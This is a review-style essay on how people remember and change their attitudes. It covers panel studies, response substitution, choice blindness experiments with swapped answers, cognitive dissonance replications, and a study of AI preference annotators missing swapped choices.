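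Group averages are safer, because noise that raises some people's answers and lowers others' cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if a study selects people for their extreme first answers, but random assignment solves this problem too. If chance decides who hears an argument, the two groups start with similar attitudes and similar noise, and drift towards the middle by similar amounts. If memory is unbiased, both groups will recall the same first answer on average, no matter how far the argument moved one of them.

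In Wolfe and Williams's experiments, students who had read the contradicting text remembered starting about 0.9 points closer to the middle of the scale than students who had read the agreeing text, after accounting for the groups' actual first answers. Noise of the kind in the example would not produce that gap. Goethals and Reckman's control group also guards against mistaking such noise for a real effect.

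Experiments like these show that memory follows a change of attitude, but they cover only changes that researchers can bring about in an hour. Researchers can't randomly assign people to live through twenty years of cultural change, so to study slow shifts they must use panel studies, where noise and bias are harder to tell apart.

### Can people remember a trend better than a level?

People who misremember an earlier attitude might still know which way it has changed. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy* (Stroom, 2025) looked for this in a panel of 772 Dutch employees who worked from home during the pandemic. In June and November 2020, the employees rated five aspects of their working lives, including productivity, stress and satisfaction with life outside work. In November they also recalled their June ratings.

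The recalled ratings tracked the current ratings more closely than the original ones. In regressions, the weight on the November rating ranged from 0.49 to 0.73 and the weight on the June rating from 0.12 to 0.32. These weights are open to the objection about noise. In a simpler comparison of people whose ratings had changed, the recalled rating was closer to the November rating than to the June one in 60% to 81% of cases, depending on the aspect. Independent noise alone would produce about 50%, although a passing mood in November could raise the figure.

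Stress is the most interesting case. These are the typical (median) scores, arranged by when people gave them:

| When people answered | Stress in March | Stress in June | Stress in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 3.86 | 3.71 | not asked |
| November | 3.57 | 3.43 | 3.64 |

In November, people remembered less stress in June than they had reported in June, and also less than they felt in November. A pull towards the present cannot explain this, because it would put the recalled score between the other two. Ross's second step can explain it if people believed that the year had become more stressful and adjusted their memory of June to match. They remembered a rise in stress between June and November, although the scores they gave in those months did not differ significantly.

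Stroom nevertheless concludes that recalled trends are still informative. The scores people recalled in November for March and June were both lower than those given at the time, by almost the same amount, so the small improvement from March to June stayed about the same. The two drops did not differ significantly across the five aspects.

Nobody had recorded a score in March, so although people told the same story twice, it is unclear whether the story was true. Individuals were also less consistent than the averages. When a worker misremembered June by a point, their two accounts of March differed by only about 0.2 to 0.6 of a point on average.

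Only the trend from June to November can be checked against scores recorded at both times, and people's recall of it was mixed. They were wrong about stress. For satisfaction with life outside work, the median score fell from 7.00 to 6.33, but people remembered a June score of 6.67. They correctly remembered a decline, but only about half of its size.

### When people answer a different question

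A survey can ask people directly how their views have changed, instead of asking what they think now and what they thought before. In 2017, after several women accused Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, of sexual misconduct towards them when they were minors, a pollster asked 575 Alabama voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him. Some 29% answered "more likely", which appalled commentators. Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that these voters probably meant that they supported Moore anyway. This is response substitution, in which people who are asked how their view has changed report their current view, because that is what they want to express.

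To test this, Graham and Coppock let some people state their level of support before asking how a piece of information had changed it. The share reporting any change fell by about 10 percentage points, so some of the change people report is just a way of saying which side they are on.

They also compared such reports with the effects of the information in randomised experiments. One item was an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom few participants would have known. Participants read a profile of him either with or without the accusation and rated their support on a seven-point scale. They then guessed how they would have answered if they had read the other version, which the researchers call the counterfactual format. A separate group said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support Cornish.

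| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish | 87% | 24% |
| Change in support caused by the accusation | +0.02 | −2.01 |
| Change in support according to the counterfactual format | −0.49 | −1.07 |

Answers to the direct question gave the wrong impression of which party's voters the accusation had swayed. Democrats said it had put them off, but they had presumably already been unwilling to vote for Cornish. Support among Republicans fell by two points on average, yet most of those who answered the direct question said the accusation had made no difference. Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered that question.

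The pattern was similar for other topics. In 20 comparisons (ten pieces of information, each with Democrats and Republicans), the direct question gave the wrong direction for the effect 12 times and the counterfactual format 3 times. Guessing by coin toss would be wrong about 10 times. Many of the true effects were close to zero, so their direction is hard to determine by any method.

A later note, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, lists four corrections. The article had said that in all three of the counterfactual format's errors, neither estimate differed reliably from zero, but this holds for only two. In the third, the Democrats' guess about Cornish, −0.49 is clearly below zero. The other corrections fix two swapped column headings in an appendix and two slightly wrong numbers, and none alters the conclusion.

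Guessing what one would have thought without a piece of information differs from remembering what one used to think, but both require people to reconstruct an attitude they do not currently hold. The Republicans' guesses recovered only about half of the real change, much as memories do when people have changed their minds. Response substitution causes the opposite error by leading people to report changes they have not undergone. It may have affected the telephone survey in Pennsylvania, where voters who had not changed reported a change about as often as those who had. Some may only have been telling the interviewer how strongly they felt about Clinton or Dole. If so, the voters knew somewhat more about their own changes than their answers suggest.

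## Do people notice when an attitude presented as theirs is not?

People can misremember an attitude from months ago, and they can also fail to notice when an answer they gave minutes earlier has been changed. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden secretly altered people's answers and then asked people about them. About half the time, and far more often in some experiments, people took the false answer for their own and explained why they had given it. The researchers call this choice blindness.

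### Swapped photographs

The first experiment, by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, used photographs of women's faces. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, describes the card trick behind it:

1. The experimenter holds up two photographs and asks which face is more attractive. Behind each photograph is a hidden copy of the other one.
2. The participant points to a face.
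3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden copy across the table, using a sleeve to cover the photograph the participant chose.
4. The participant picks up the card, which shows the rejected face, and explains the choice.

Each participant chose one face from each of 15 pairs, and in three cases the experimenters swapped the chosen face for the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% still counted as missed after the experiment had ended. Some participants explained their choice by citing features that only the face in their hand had. This is confabulation, or sincerely giving reasons that cannot be the real ones. Others mentioned features of the face they had actually chosen, although it was no longer in front of them.

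Before revealing the trick, the experimenters asked participants whether they would notice if someone swapped their choice. Almost everyone said yes.

In a later experiment with 60 people, described in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones, including swaps they reported only afterwards. But people may hardly care which of two strangers is more attractive, and unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. So missing these swaps is weak evidence about whether people would recognise their own moral or political opinions.

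### Reversed opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated broad principles and half rated current issues, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

The first page of the questionnaire had a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of those statements. The ratings didn't change, so a person who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to strongly agree that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three answers, two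 of which had been reversed.

Hall and colleagues defined detection generously. They counted a reversal as detected if the participant showed any sign of noticing it, such as changing the rating or saying that they must have misread the question. They also counted it if, when asked increasingly pointed questions afterwards, the participant said that something had felt wrong and could identify the statement. By this definition, people detected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues. These figures exclude answers at the midpoint, which a reversal does not change.

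Three raters then judged the recorded explanations without knowing the original answers. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their real view.

During the 2010 Swedish general election, the same group altered people's answers on the issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). While each participant filled in 12 answers, the experimenter secretly filled in a matching sheet that favoured the other coalition, then stuck it over the original. The 113 participants who received a false sheet discussed an average of four altered answers each. They corrected 22% of these answers, and 47% of the participants corrected none.

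The experimenter and the participant then added up the answers to see which coalition the answers favoured. For 92% of participants, the total pointed to the coalition they had not favoured, and all of these people accepted the total as theirs. On a 100-point scale, voting intentions moved an average of 16 points towards the false result, compared with 2 points among 47 people whose answers the experimenters did not alter. One in ten switched to the other coalition. The researchers' headline figure, that 48% were open to switching, is less impressive because it includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after.

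The effect on voting did not appear in Argentina. Before the 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues repeated the procedure with 56 people in Buenos Aires (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants detected 40% of the altered answers, and none switched candidates. In an online version with 3,106 people, participants detected 45% of the altered answers, and 5% of participants changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group. The difference was not statistically significant.

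Some of the Argentinians said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, or that the questions had left out what mattered to them. In Sweden too, about half of the people whose vote did not change cited their ideology or how they had voted before. People may lose track of their position on petrol tax but still know which party or ideology they support.

### Arguing for an answer one never gave

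The researchers revealed the trick at the end of the Swedish surveys, so the surveys could not show whether a false answer has a lasting effect. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week before revealing it. They ran the experiment with 140 people recruited at Lund University, then repeated it with 232 more.

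Participants used a tablet to rate 12 policy proposals, such as free homework help for all schoolchildren, by marking a line from 0 to 100. They also rated how confident they were. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these answers to the opposite side of the midpoint, somewhere between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. A person who had opposed free homework help at 20 might now see a mark at 75.

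The researchers then randomly assigned half of the participants to read out the proposal and state their position, and the other half to also explain their reasons. The experimenter asked why they held the view but did not argue. Participants could redraw any mark by pressing a button, and the experimenter pointed this out to anyone who hesitated. The researchers counted an alteration as detected only if the participant redrew the mark, which happened for 48% of the alterations in the first experiment and 50% in the second.

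They rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The figures below show the average shift towards the false answer, in points out of 100, calculated from the researchers' combined estimates for both experiments.

| What the participant did | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and stated it | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30 | 20 |
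| Corrected it, after stating it | 3 | 2 |
| Corrected it, after being asked for reasons | 4 | 2 |

After a week, about half of the shift remained among people who had only stated the false answer, and two thirds among those who had argued for it. In the first experiment, 73% of the accepted answers had switched to the other side of the midpoint minutes later, and 41% were on that side a week later. In the second, the figures were 67% and 47%. Among answers the tablet had not altered, 12% in the first experiment and 17% in the second were on the other side after a week.

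The table probably overstates the effect, because people were more likely to accept an alteration when they were unsure of their original answer, and such answers may move more anyway. It is safer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with all the unaltered ones, because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. By this measure, altering an answer moved it by about 13 points within minutes in the first experiment and 12 in the second. A week later, the effect of this single false mark, which nobody had mentioned again, was still about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

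The same problem affects the finding about giving reasons. Among the altered answers that people accepted, giving reasons added about ten points to the shift in each experiment. But people who had to give reasons corrected somewhat more of the alterations (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second). If looking for reasons helped people with firmer views spot the error, those who still accepted it would have been the people whose views were easiest to change. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, giving reasons added only about three points, which was not significant in either experiment.

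In the second experiment, the time people spent arguing also had no clear relation to the shift among accepted answers, though it ranged from 36 seconds to more than four minutes. But among corrected answers, people who took longer ended up slightly closer to the false position. The researchers had the impression that these participants had begun to argue for the false answer before realising it was wrong.

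Strandberg and colleagues explain the shift by suggesting that people work out their attitudes partly from what they have said and done, as the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory. After accepting a false answer, a participant has a memory of the real answer and a conflicting mark on the screen. Someone who trusts both equally would reasonably settle halfway between them, which is roughly where participants were a few minutes later.

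The researchers did not ask participants a week later what they had originally answered or whether their views had changed. So the experiments show that a false record can change an attitude, but not whether people notice the change.

### Which alterations people catch

People with extreme views correct more of the alterations made to their answers. In the moral survey, people were more likely to notice that a rating had been reversed when it was further from the midpoint. They still missed 31% of the reversals at the ends of the scale, where complete agreement had become complete disagreement.

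Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, looked for other traits that help. They altered three answers for each of 118 people, who corrected 58% of the alterations. The researchers tested whether corrections were more common among people who:

- thought the issue important or tied to their values
- were sure of their view
- enjoyed thinking hard
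- liked to be consistent
- took an interest in politics or were politically active.

Only the extremity of the original answer clearly predicted correction. It was a much stronger predictor than how far past the midpoint the tablet had moved the mark, so the size of the move alone does not explain which answers people corrected. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed weaker effects, and confidence in one's view came close to being a clear predictor. In the 2018 experiments, people had been more confident in the answers they later corrected (average ratings of 70 and 77 out of 100) than in those they did not correct (56 and 58).

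The results for political engagement are mixed. In the moral survey, politically active people were better at spotting reversals on current issues than on broad principles. In the Swedish election survey, people who said they were politically engaged or certain of their views corrected no more answers than anyone else. In the second of the 2018 experiments, left-leaning participants corrected more answers, as did those who scored well on three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. *Depolarizing American voters* found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback about their ratings of presidential candidates.

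Some participants must have had no real attitude to begin with, since moderate and uncertain answers are the easiest to alter. A person who barely leans one way has little reason to object to a mark that leans the other. But in the moral survey, the reversals people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on a nine-point scale. And in the 2018 experiments, at least 83% of the unaltered answers were on the same side of the midpoint a week later. Most people had views stable enough to give again when nobody interfered, but they often didn't reject a false answer.

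Even people who reject a false answer rarely know how it got there. Only one person in the Swedish election survey suspected the researchers of altering anything, and the rest thought they had misread a question or marked the wrong end of the scale. In the 2019 experiment, participants put 37% of their corrections down to having misunderstood something and 34% down to the equipment, which was close to the truth. For the other 29%, they said they had changed their mind since answering, mistaking an error in the record for a change in their own opinion.

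### Noticing without saying so

Someone who notices a false answer may keep quiet to be polite, or may trust the researcher's paperwork more than their own memory. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this in the moral survey by telling participants that they had no time limit and that nobody would judge or dispute their opinions. They also argued that participants could easily have said they had ticked the wrong box, and that they seemed too surprised at the end to have been hiding anything.

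But this evidence is indirect, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that many people notice a swap and say nothing. On a computer, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs 30 times, and another 23 people chose between faces. The computer later showed each participant the rejected picture on eight of the trials and asked for reasons. After explaining the trick, the researchers gave participants a sheet with all the pairs and asked which had been swapped.

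| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps they identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped pairs they picked by mistake | 3% | 9% |

Ten people in the photograph group had reported no swaps, but afterwards they identified most of the swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. If they knew at the time that they had not chosen it, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

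The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for unswapped ones, even when people did not report a swap. This does not prove that people were aware of the swap, since pupils can react to something a person has not consciously noticed. The memory test has a similar weakness, because someone who remembers both the picture they chose and the one they had to explain can work out afterwards that they differed, without having noticed at the time.

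Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments with sleight of hand. Their participants also had more chances to grow suspicious, because each saw eight swaps, and they reported more swaps as the experiment went on. The contrast between photographs and faces suggests that noticing a swap without reporting it depends heavily on how memorable the choices are. Nobody has given the same memory test to people whose political answers were altered.

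Some people in the online experiment in Argentina may have had doubts about the altered answers. Participants rated their confidence in each answer before saying whether they wanted to change it. When they let an altered answer stand, their average confidence was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but a person with a slight, conscious doubt might also give a lower rating and leave the answer unchanged.

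The share of people who fail to notice is therefore probably smaller than the share who say nothing. But silent noticing does not easily explain the shifts a week later, because people who privately rejected the false answer should have gone back to their own. Grassi and colleagues suggest that some participants notice that the answer is wrong, reconsider, and knowingly change their minds. If so, asking them directly at the follow-up could have shown that they were aware of the change.

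### Annotators who compare AI responses

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate program called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. After choosing, on some pairs, they saw a new page with a single response labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked to give reasons for their choice. For four pairs per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Annotators missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

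Wu's definition of detection was much stricter than the one in the moral survey. A swap counted as detected only if the annotator wrote that this was not the response they had chosen, so anyone who noticed and kept quiet counted as missing it. The written reasons give a more varied picture:

| What the written reasons contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| A statement that the response was the wrong one | 9% |
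| Details from the response the annotator had chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the response shown in its place | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

Clear confabulation therefore occurred in about a fifth of the swaps. In a third of them, annotators justified the choice they had really made. One praised a response for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, although only the response they had originally chosen did so. Wu interprets such cases as implicit memory of the original choice. Some annotators may instead have never read the text on the second page and written their reasons from memory, in which case they failed to check the page but still remembered their preference.

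Wu made the swap after the annotator had chosen, so the recorded choice would still have been correct, and annotators normally don't have to give reasons. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for the data that developers use. But it suggests that if software recorded the wrong response as the preferred one, showing annotators their recorded choices and asking them to explain would catch few of the errors. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference data. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, but someone found it only months after release, by inspecting the data by hand.

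Developers might not see such errors in their usual tests either. Wu reversed some of the labels in a set of preference data and trained reward models on it. With 10% of the labels reversed, a small reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for better and worse responses. Halving the gap for a larger model took about 33%.

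The annotators' preferences may also have been weak before anyone swapped them. They agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%. If many preferences form only when the question is asked, what a reward model learns depends partly on how the developers ask the question. The swaps cannot measure how common this is. Asking annotators to compare the same pairs again a week later would be a better test, which Wu lists as future work.

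### False records and gradual drift

In all these experiments, researchers plant a false record of an attitude or choice. When an attitude drifts gradually, there is no false record to notice. The man whose support for legal marijuana rises from 3 to 6 over two years never sees a sheet that wrongly records his answer as 6. We therefore can't use the detection rates to estimate how often people notice drift. The experiments also don't show that attitudes drift when people fail to monitor them, since the unaltered answers hardly changed on average in a week.

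The experiments show how weakly people monitor their attitudes, even in favourable conditions. In the political surveys, participants had stated their view minutes earlier, the false answer was on the opposite side of the scale, and they had to look at it and talk about it. They still let at least two fifths of the alterations pass in every experiment. Someone whose opinion shifts by a fraction of a point each month gets no such prompt, and their current opinion always feels like their own. They would probably do no better, although these experiments do not test this.

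In choice blindness, a false belief about a past view shifts the present one, which is the reverse of consistency bias. The two effects could reinforce each other if a person whose view has shifted slightly remembers having always held it, and then holds it more firmly because of that supposed history. No experiment has followed people through such a cycle. A closer everyday match for the choice blindness procedure is approving an opinion drafted by an AI writing assistant, because this leaves a record, in the person's name, of something they may never have thought.

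## Does dissonance reduction change attitudes and hide the change?

In choice blindness experiments, people come to agree with answers they never gave. People may also come to agree with something they knowingly said or did against their own view. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts or acting against one's attitudes. The psychologist Leon Festinger, who set out the theory in 1957, argued that this discomfort pushes people to restore consistency. For example, a woman who has argued in public for a policy she dislikes might reduce her discomfort by coming to like the policy, since she can't take back the speech.

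She might also be more comfortable if she forgot that she once disliked it, because her old attitude still clashes with the speech. Dissonance could therefore both change an attitude and hide the change, which would give people a motive for consistency bias.

### Two experiments and two theories

In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith gave people a tedious task, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell another participant that it had been interesting. Rodriguez (2013) explains in *False Memories for Dissonance Inducing Events* that people paid $1 later rated the task more favourably than a control group who had told no lie, while people paid $20 did not. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that $20 was enough reason to lie, so the lie caused little discomfort. They thought that people paid $1 lacked a good enough reason and reduced their discomfort by deciding that the task had been fairly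 interesting.

Psychologists call this design induced compliance. In most later versions, students write an essay against their own view, and researchers vary how free the students feel instead of how much they earn. The experimenter reminds some students that they may refuse and tells the others to write. Students who feel free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so dissonance theorists expect their attitudes to change more. According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, early researchers came to treat choice as necessary for this kind of attitude change.

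The other standard experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, is called free choice. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Dissonance theorists say that the rejected item's good points make people uneasy about their decision, so they play those points down.

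Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the same results without assuming any discomfort, because people may judge their own behaviour much as an observer would. An observer who hears someone praise a task for $1 will guess that the person enjoyed it, but will learn little if the person was paid $20. On Bem's account, people who told the lie drew the same conclusions about themselves.

### Why the two sides argued about memory

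Bem's account has difficulty with people who remember their earlier attitudes, because someone who knows that she opposed a policy last week has no need to infer her opinion from an essay she wrote. Bem and McConnell (1970) therefore tested whether people remember their earlier attitudes. Participants stated an attitude, later wrote an essay against it, and then tried to recall what they had first said. Their recollections were close to their new attitudes. If the old attitude no longer comes to mind, people have good reason to infer their opinion from their behaviour instead.

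But the finding also fits dissonance theory. Dissonance requires people to hold their old attitude only when it clashes with what they are doing. Once the attitude has changed, forgetting the old one would help keep the discomfort away. The experiment was also small, with 48 people in three groups.

Reminding people of their old attitude seemed a better way to separate the theories, because they predict opposite effects (Greenwald, 1975). If dissonance causes the change, a reminder should increase it by making the clash with the essay more obvious. If people are inferring their attitude from the essay, a reminder should reduce the change, because they no longer have to guess.

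Dissonance theorists have since found ways to explain both outcomes. In experiments that Rodriguez describes, Simon, Greenberg and Brehm (1995) reminded people of their attitudes just before they acted against them. The attitudes became harder to change, and people instead played down the importance of what they had done. Simon and colleagues considered playing down the act another way of reducing dissonance. So when a reminder reduces attitude change, that is no longer clear evidence for Bem.

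### What students remembered after arguing for higher fees

Bem and McConnell's experiment left open whether dissonance itself distorts memory. Rodriguez tested this in a doctoral dissertation with 121 students at a New York college, and later published the experiment with Deryn Strange, who had supervised it. It went as follows:

1. Students answered an online survey about college policies. On an 11-point scale, they rated whether tuition should rise by 10%, whether a rise would benefit them and whether it would put too much strain on them.
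2. Two days later, in the laboratory, they wrote an essay in favour of the rise. Half read that chance had assigned them to that side, and half read that writing in favour was completely voluntary.
3. They rated the rise again and said how responsible they felt for the essay.
4. They tried to repeat their answers from the online survey, and to recall which instruction they had read and which statement they had signed.

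The volunteers became more favourable to the rise than the assigned students. They also remembered having been more favourable two days earlier than they really were:

| How far remembered answers differed from original ones | Volunteers | Assigned students |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition should rise | +0.96 | −0.31 |
| A rise would benefit me | +1.79 | +0.33 |

Volunteering moved students' current attitude on whether tuition should rise by about 1.33 points and their memory of their original attitude by 1.27, a displacement of about 0.95. On average, then, they remembered almost none of the extra change. On the benefit question, the figures were 2.20 and 1.46, a displacement of about 0.66. Volunteering had no significant effect on attitudes or memories for the question about strain. Memories of 11 answers about other college policies did not differ significantly between the groups, so the volunteers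 had not simply grown fonder of the college.

About 40% of the volunteers also misremembered why they had written the essay. They picked the wrong instruction in the memory test, recalling that they had been assigned by chance. Only 6% of the assigned students made the opposite mistake. Someone who remembers an order instead of a free choice has an excuse for their behaviour.

The voluntary instruction was not inherently harder to remember. In a pilot test, 60 other students read the same two instructions but wrote against the rise, as most would have wanted to, and both groups made few errors. But the volunteers in the main experiment may never have felt very free. On an 11-point scale, they rated their sense of choice at only 6.2 on average, compared with 4.8 among the assigned students. Some may have picked "randomly assigned" because it better described how the request felt. A motive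 to deny having had a choice should also have distorted students' memory of the statement they had signed, but the two groups remembered it about equally well, and 86% of all students got it right.

In a companion experiment, *Dissonance-induced false memories* (Rodriguez and Strange, 2014), participants chose between two smartphones. People who faced a difficult choice later remembered it as easier and more satisfying than they had said at the time. The error was about as large immediately afterwards as two days later. The experiment also tested whether people would misremember the phones in favour of the one they chose, but most could not recall the specifications at all, which left 18 people for that analysis.

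### When a choice only reveals a preference

Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that free-choice experiments have a statistical flaw. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives further information about what a person liked all along. Ratings made after the choice can therefore move towards it even if nobody's preferences have changed.

Suppose that a man gives two prints a 5 each. Because his ratings are imprecise, his true liking for each print is either 4 or 6, with equal chances. He takes home the one he truly likes more, or tosses a coin if he likes them equally. He then rates both again, this time accurately. There are four equally likely cases:

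| True liking for the first and second print | New rating of chosen print | New rating of rejected print |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

On average, the chosen print has gained half a point and the rejected one has lost half a point. Dissonance theorists would predict this pattern, but the man's tastes have not changed.

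Researchers can correct for the artefact by having a control group rate the prints twice before choosing. The choice can't have influenced either rating, so any gap that opens between the two prints in this group is the artefact. Only a wider gap among people who chose after the first rating and before the second indicates a real change.

Chen and Risen found little or no real change once they controlled for the artefact, but later studies gave the theory more support. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the artefact, with 2,191 participants. They found that making a choice changed preferences by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they saw no sign that unpublished failures explained the result.

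Johansson (2013) avoided the artefact by using choice blindness experiments, which swap the face a person chose for the one they rejected. If choices only reveal preferences, people who received the rejected face should go on to rate it lower, since they had preferred the other one. Instead, they rated it as more attractive than before and chose it more often in a second round. Believing that one has chosen something therefore seems enough to make it more appealing.

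The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences* (2021) describes a large online experiment on decisions under risk. The researchers fixed their methods in advance and found no effect of choosing on preferences.

The artefact also weakens the evidence from *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction*, an earlier free-choice study. People with amnesia changed their ratings as much as people with normal memories did, and so did people with normal memories who had to divide their attention. The researchers concluded that attitudes can change after a choice without any conscious memory of the conflict. If so, a person might not recall any discomfort or know what had changed their mind. But imprecise ratings would produce an apparent change in people with amnesia too, so the experiment needs repeating with a control for the artefact.

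### Essays in 39 laboratories

Induced compliance does not have this flaw, because researchers randomly assign who writes which essay. Its weakness was small samples. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) found just over a hundred experiments that varied students' freedom to refuse an essay, with a median of 13.5 people per group. A study needs about 86 per group to reliably detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology, and none of these experiments had that many. A literature of small studies can look convincing if researchers publish mainly the ones that found an effect.

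Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) therefore ran a much larger test, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries and included 3,822 of them in the main analysis. They modelled the procedure on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people per group and found an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

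Most of the students rated an unpopular policy at least a week before the main session, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The policy was a rise in tuition fees in nearly every laboratory, though one used classes at six in the morning. In the main session, students had up to five minutes to write arguments that would supposedly go to a university committee. Some argued for the policy after a reminder that they could refuse, and others did so because the experimenter told them to. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into.

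| Average | For the policy, free to refuse | For the policy, told to write | Other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support before the essay | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support after the essay | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Discomfort while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

(Some students rated the policy only after the essay, so the changes don't exactly match the difference between the before and after figures.)

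Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it made almost no difference to their attitudes. They moved 0.03 points more than students who had to write, or 0.017 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11. Even the top of that range is far below what the older studies had reported.

Writing in favour of the policy did change attitudes. Support rose by about half a point (0.31 standard deviations) more among free students who argued for it than among those who wrote about other topics. This comparison is needed because support also rose in the other-topics group, by 0.47 points. Most students had started near the bottom of the scale, where ratings have little room to move except upwards. Average support among the free students who argued for the policy was still only 2.6 out of 9 afterwards, so most remained firmly opposed.

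### Is discomfort the cause?

Students who argued against their own view felt somewhat more uncomfortable than the others, and considerably more conflicted, as Festinger would have expected. But among the students who had a free choice and argued for the policy, each extra point of discomfort was associated with 0.28 points less support for it after the essay, and each extra point of conflict with 0.32 points less. If those feelings had driven the change, students who felt them more strongly should have moved further towards the policy.

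This does not rule out discomfort as a cause. The students who most hated the policy probably felt worst about defending it and were also the hardest to persuade. Students also reported their feelings after giving their new attitude, when changing their minds might already have relieved the discomfort and affected their memory of it. Vaidis and colleagues note that they did not design the experiment to settle how feelings affect attitudes. Still, the largest experiment on dissonance provides no evidence that discomfort produced the change.

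The students may have persuaded themselves. Someone who spends five minutes looking for good arguments for higher fees may find one or two, whether or not the task was voluntary or unpleasant. Self-persuasion explains better than Bem's theory why choice made no difference. Under Bem's theory choice should matter, because an observer would learn less about a student's real opinion from an essay the student had to write. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they can't rule self-persuasion out. A group that read the same arguments without writing them, or one that already supported the policy, could have helped separate the explanations.

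Defending the older research, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2024) replied that the students who had to write still felt fairly free. The students' average rating of their freedom, 4.44, was close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. They may therefore have felt dissonance too, and changed their attitudes for the same reason as the others. Sleegers and colleagues answered that the equivalent group had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, all of which researchers had still interpreted as supporting the theory.

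Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the replication data by how free each student felt rather than by what the experimenter said. Among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer favoured it more afterwards. But students who strongly objected to higher fees might have felt less free and also been less willing to change their minds, so the link need not mean that feeling free causes attitude change.

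The two replies are also hard to combine. If feeling freer steadily increased attitude change, the reminder should have increased it, because it raised the sense of freedom by two points. The reminder could have had no effect only if dissonance were already at full strength among students who felt moderately free, and in that case the link that Pauer and colleagues found must have some other cause.

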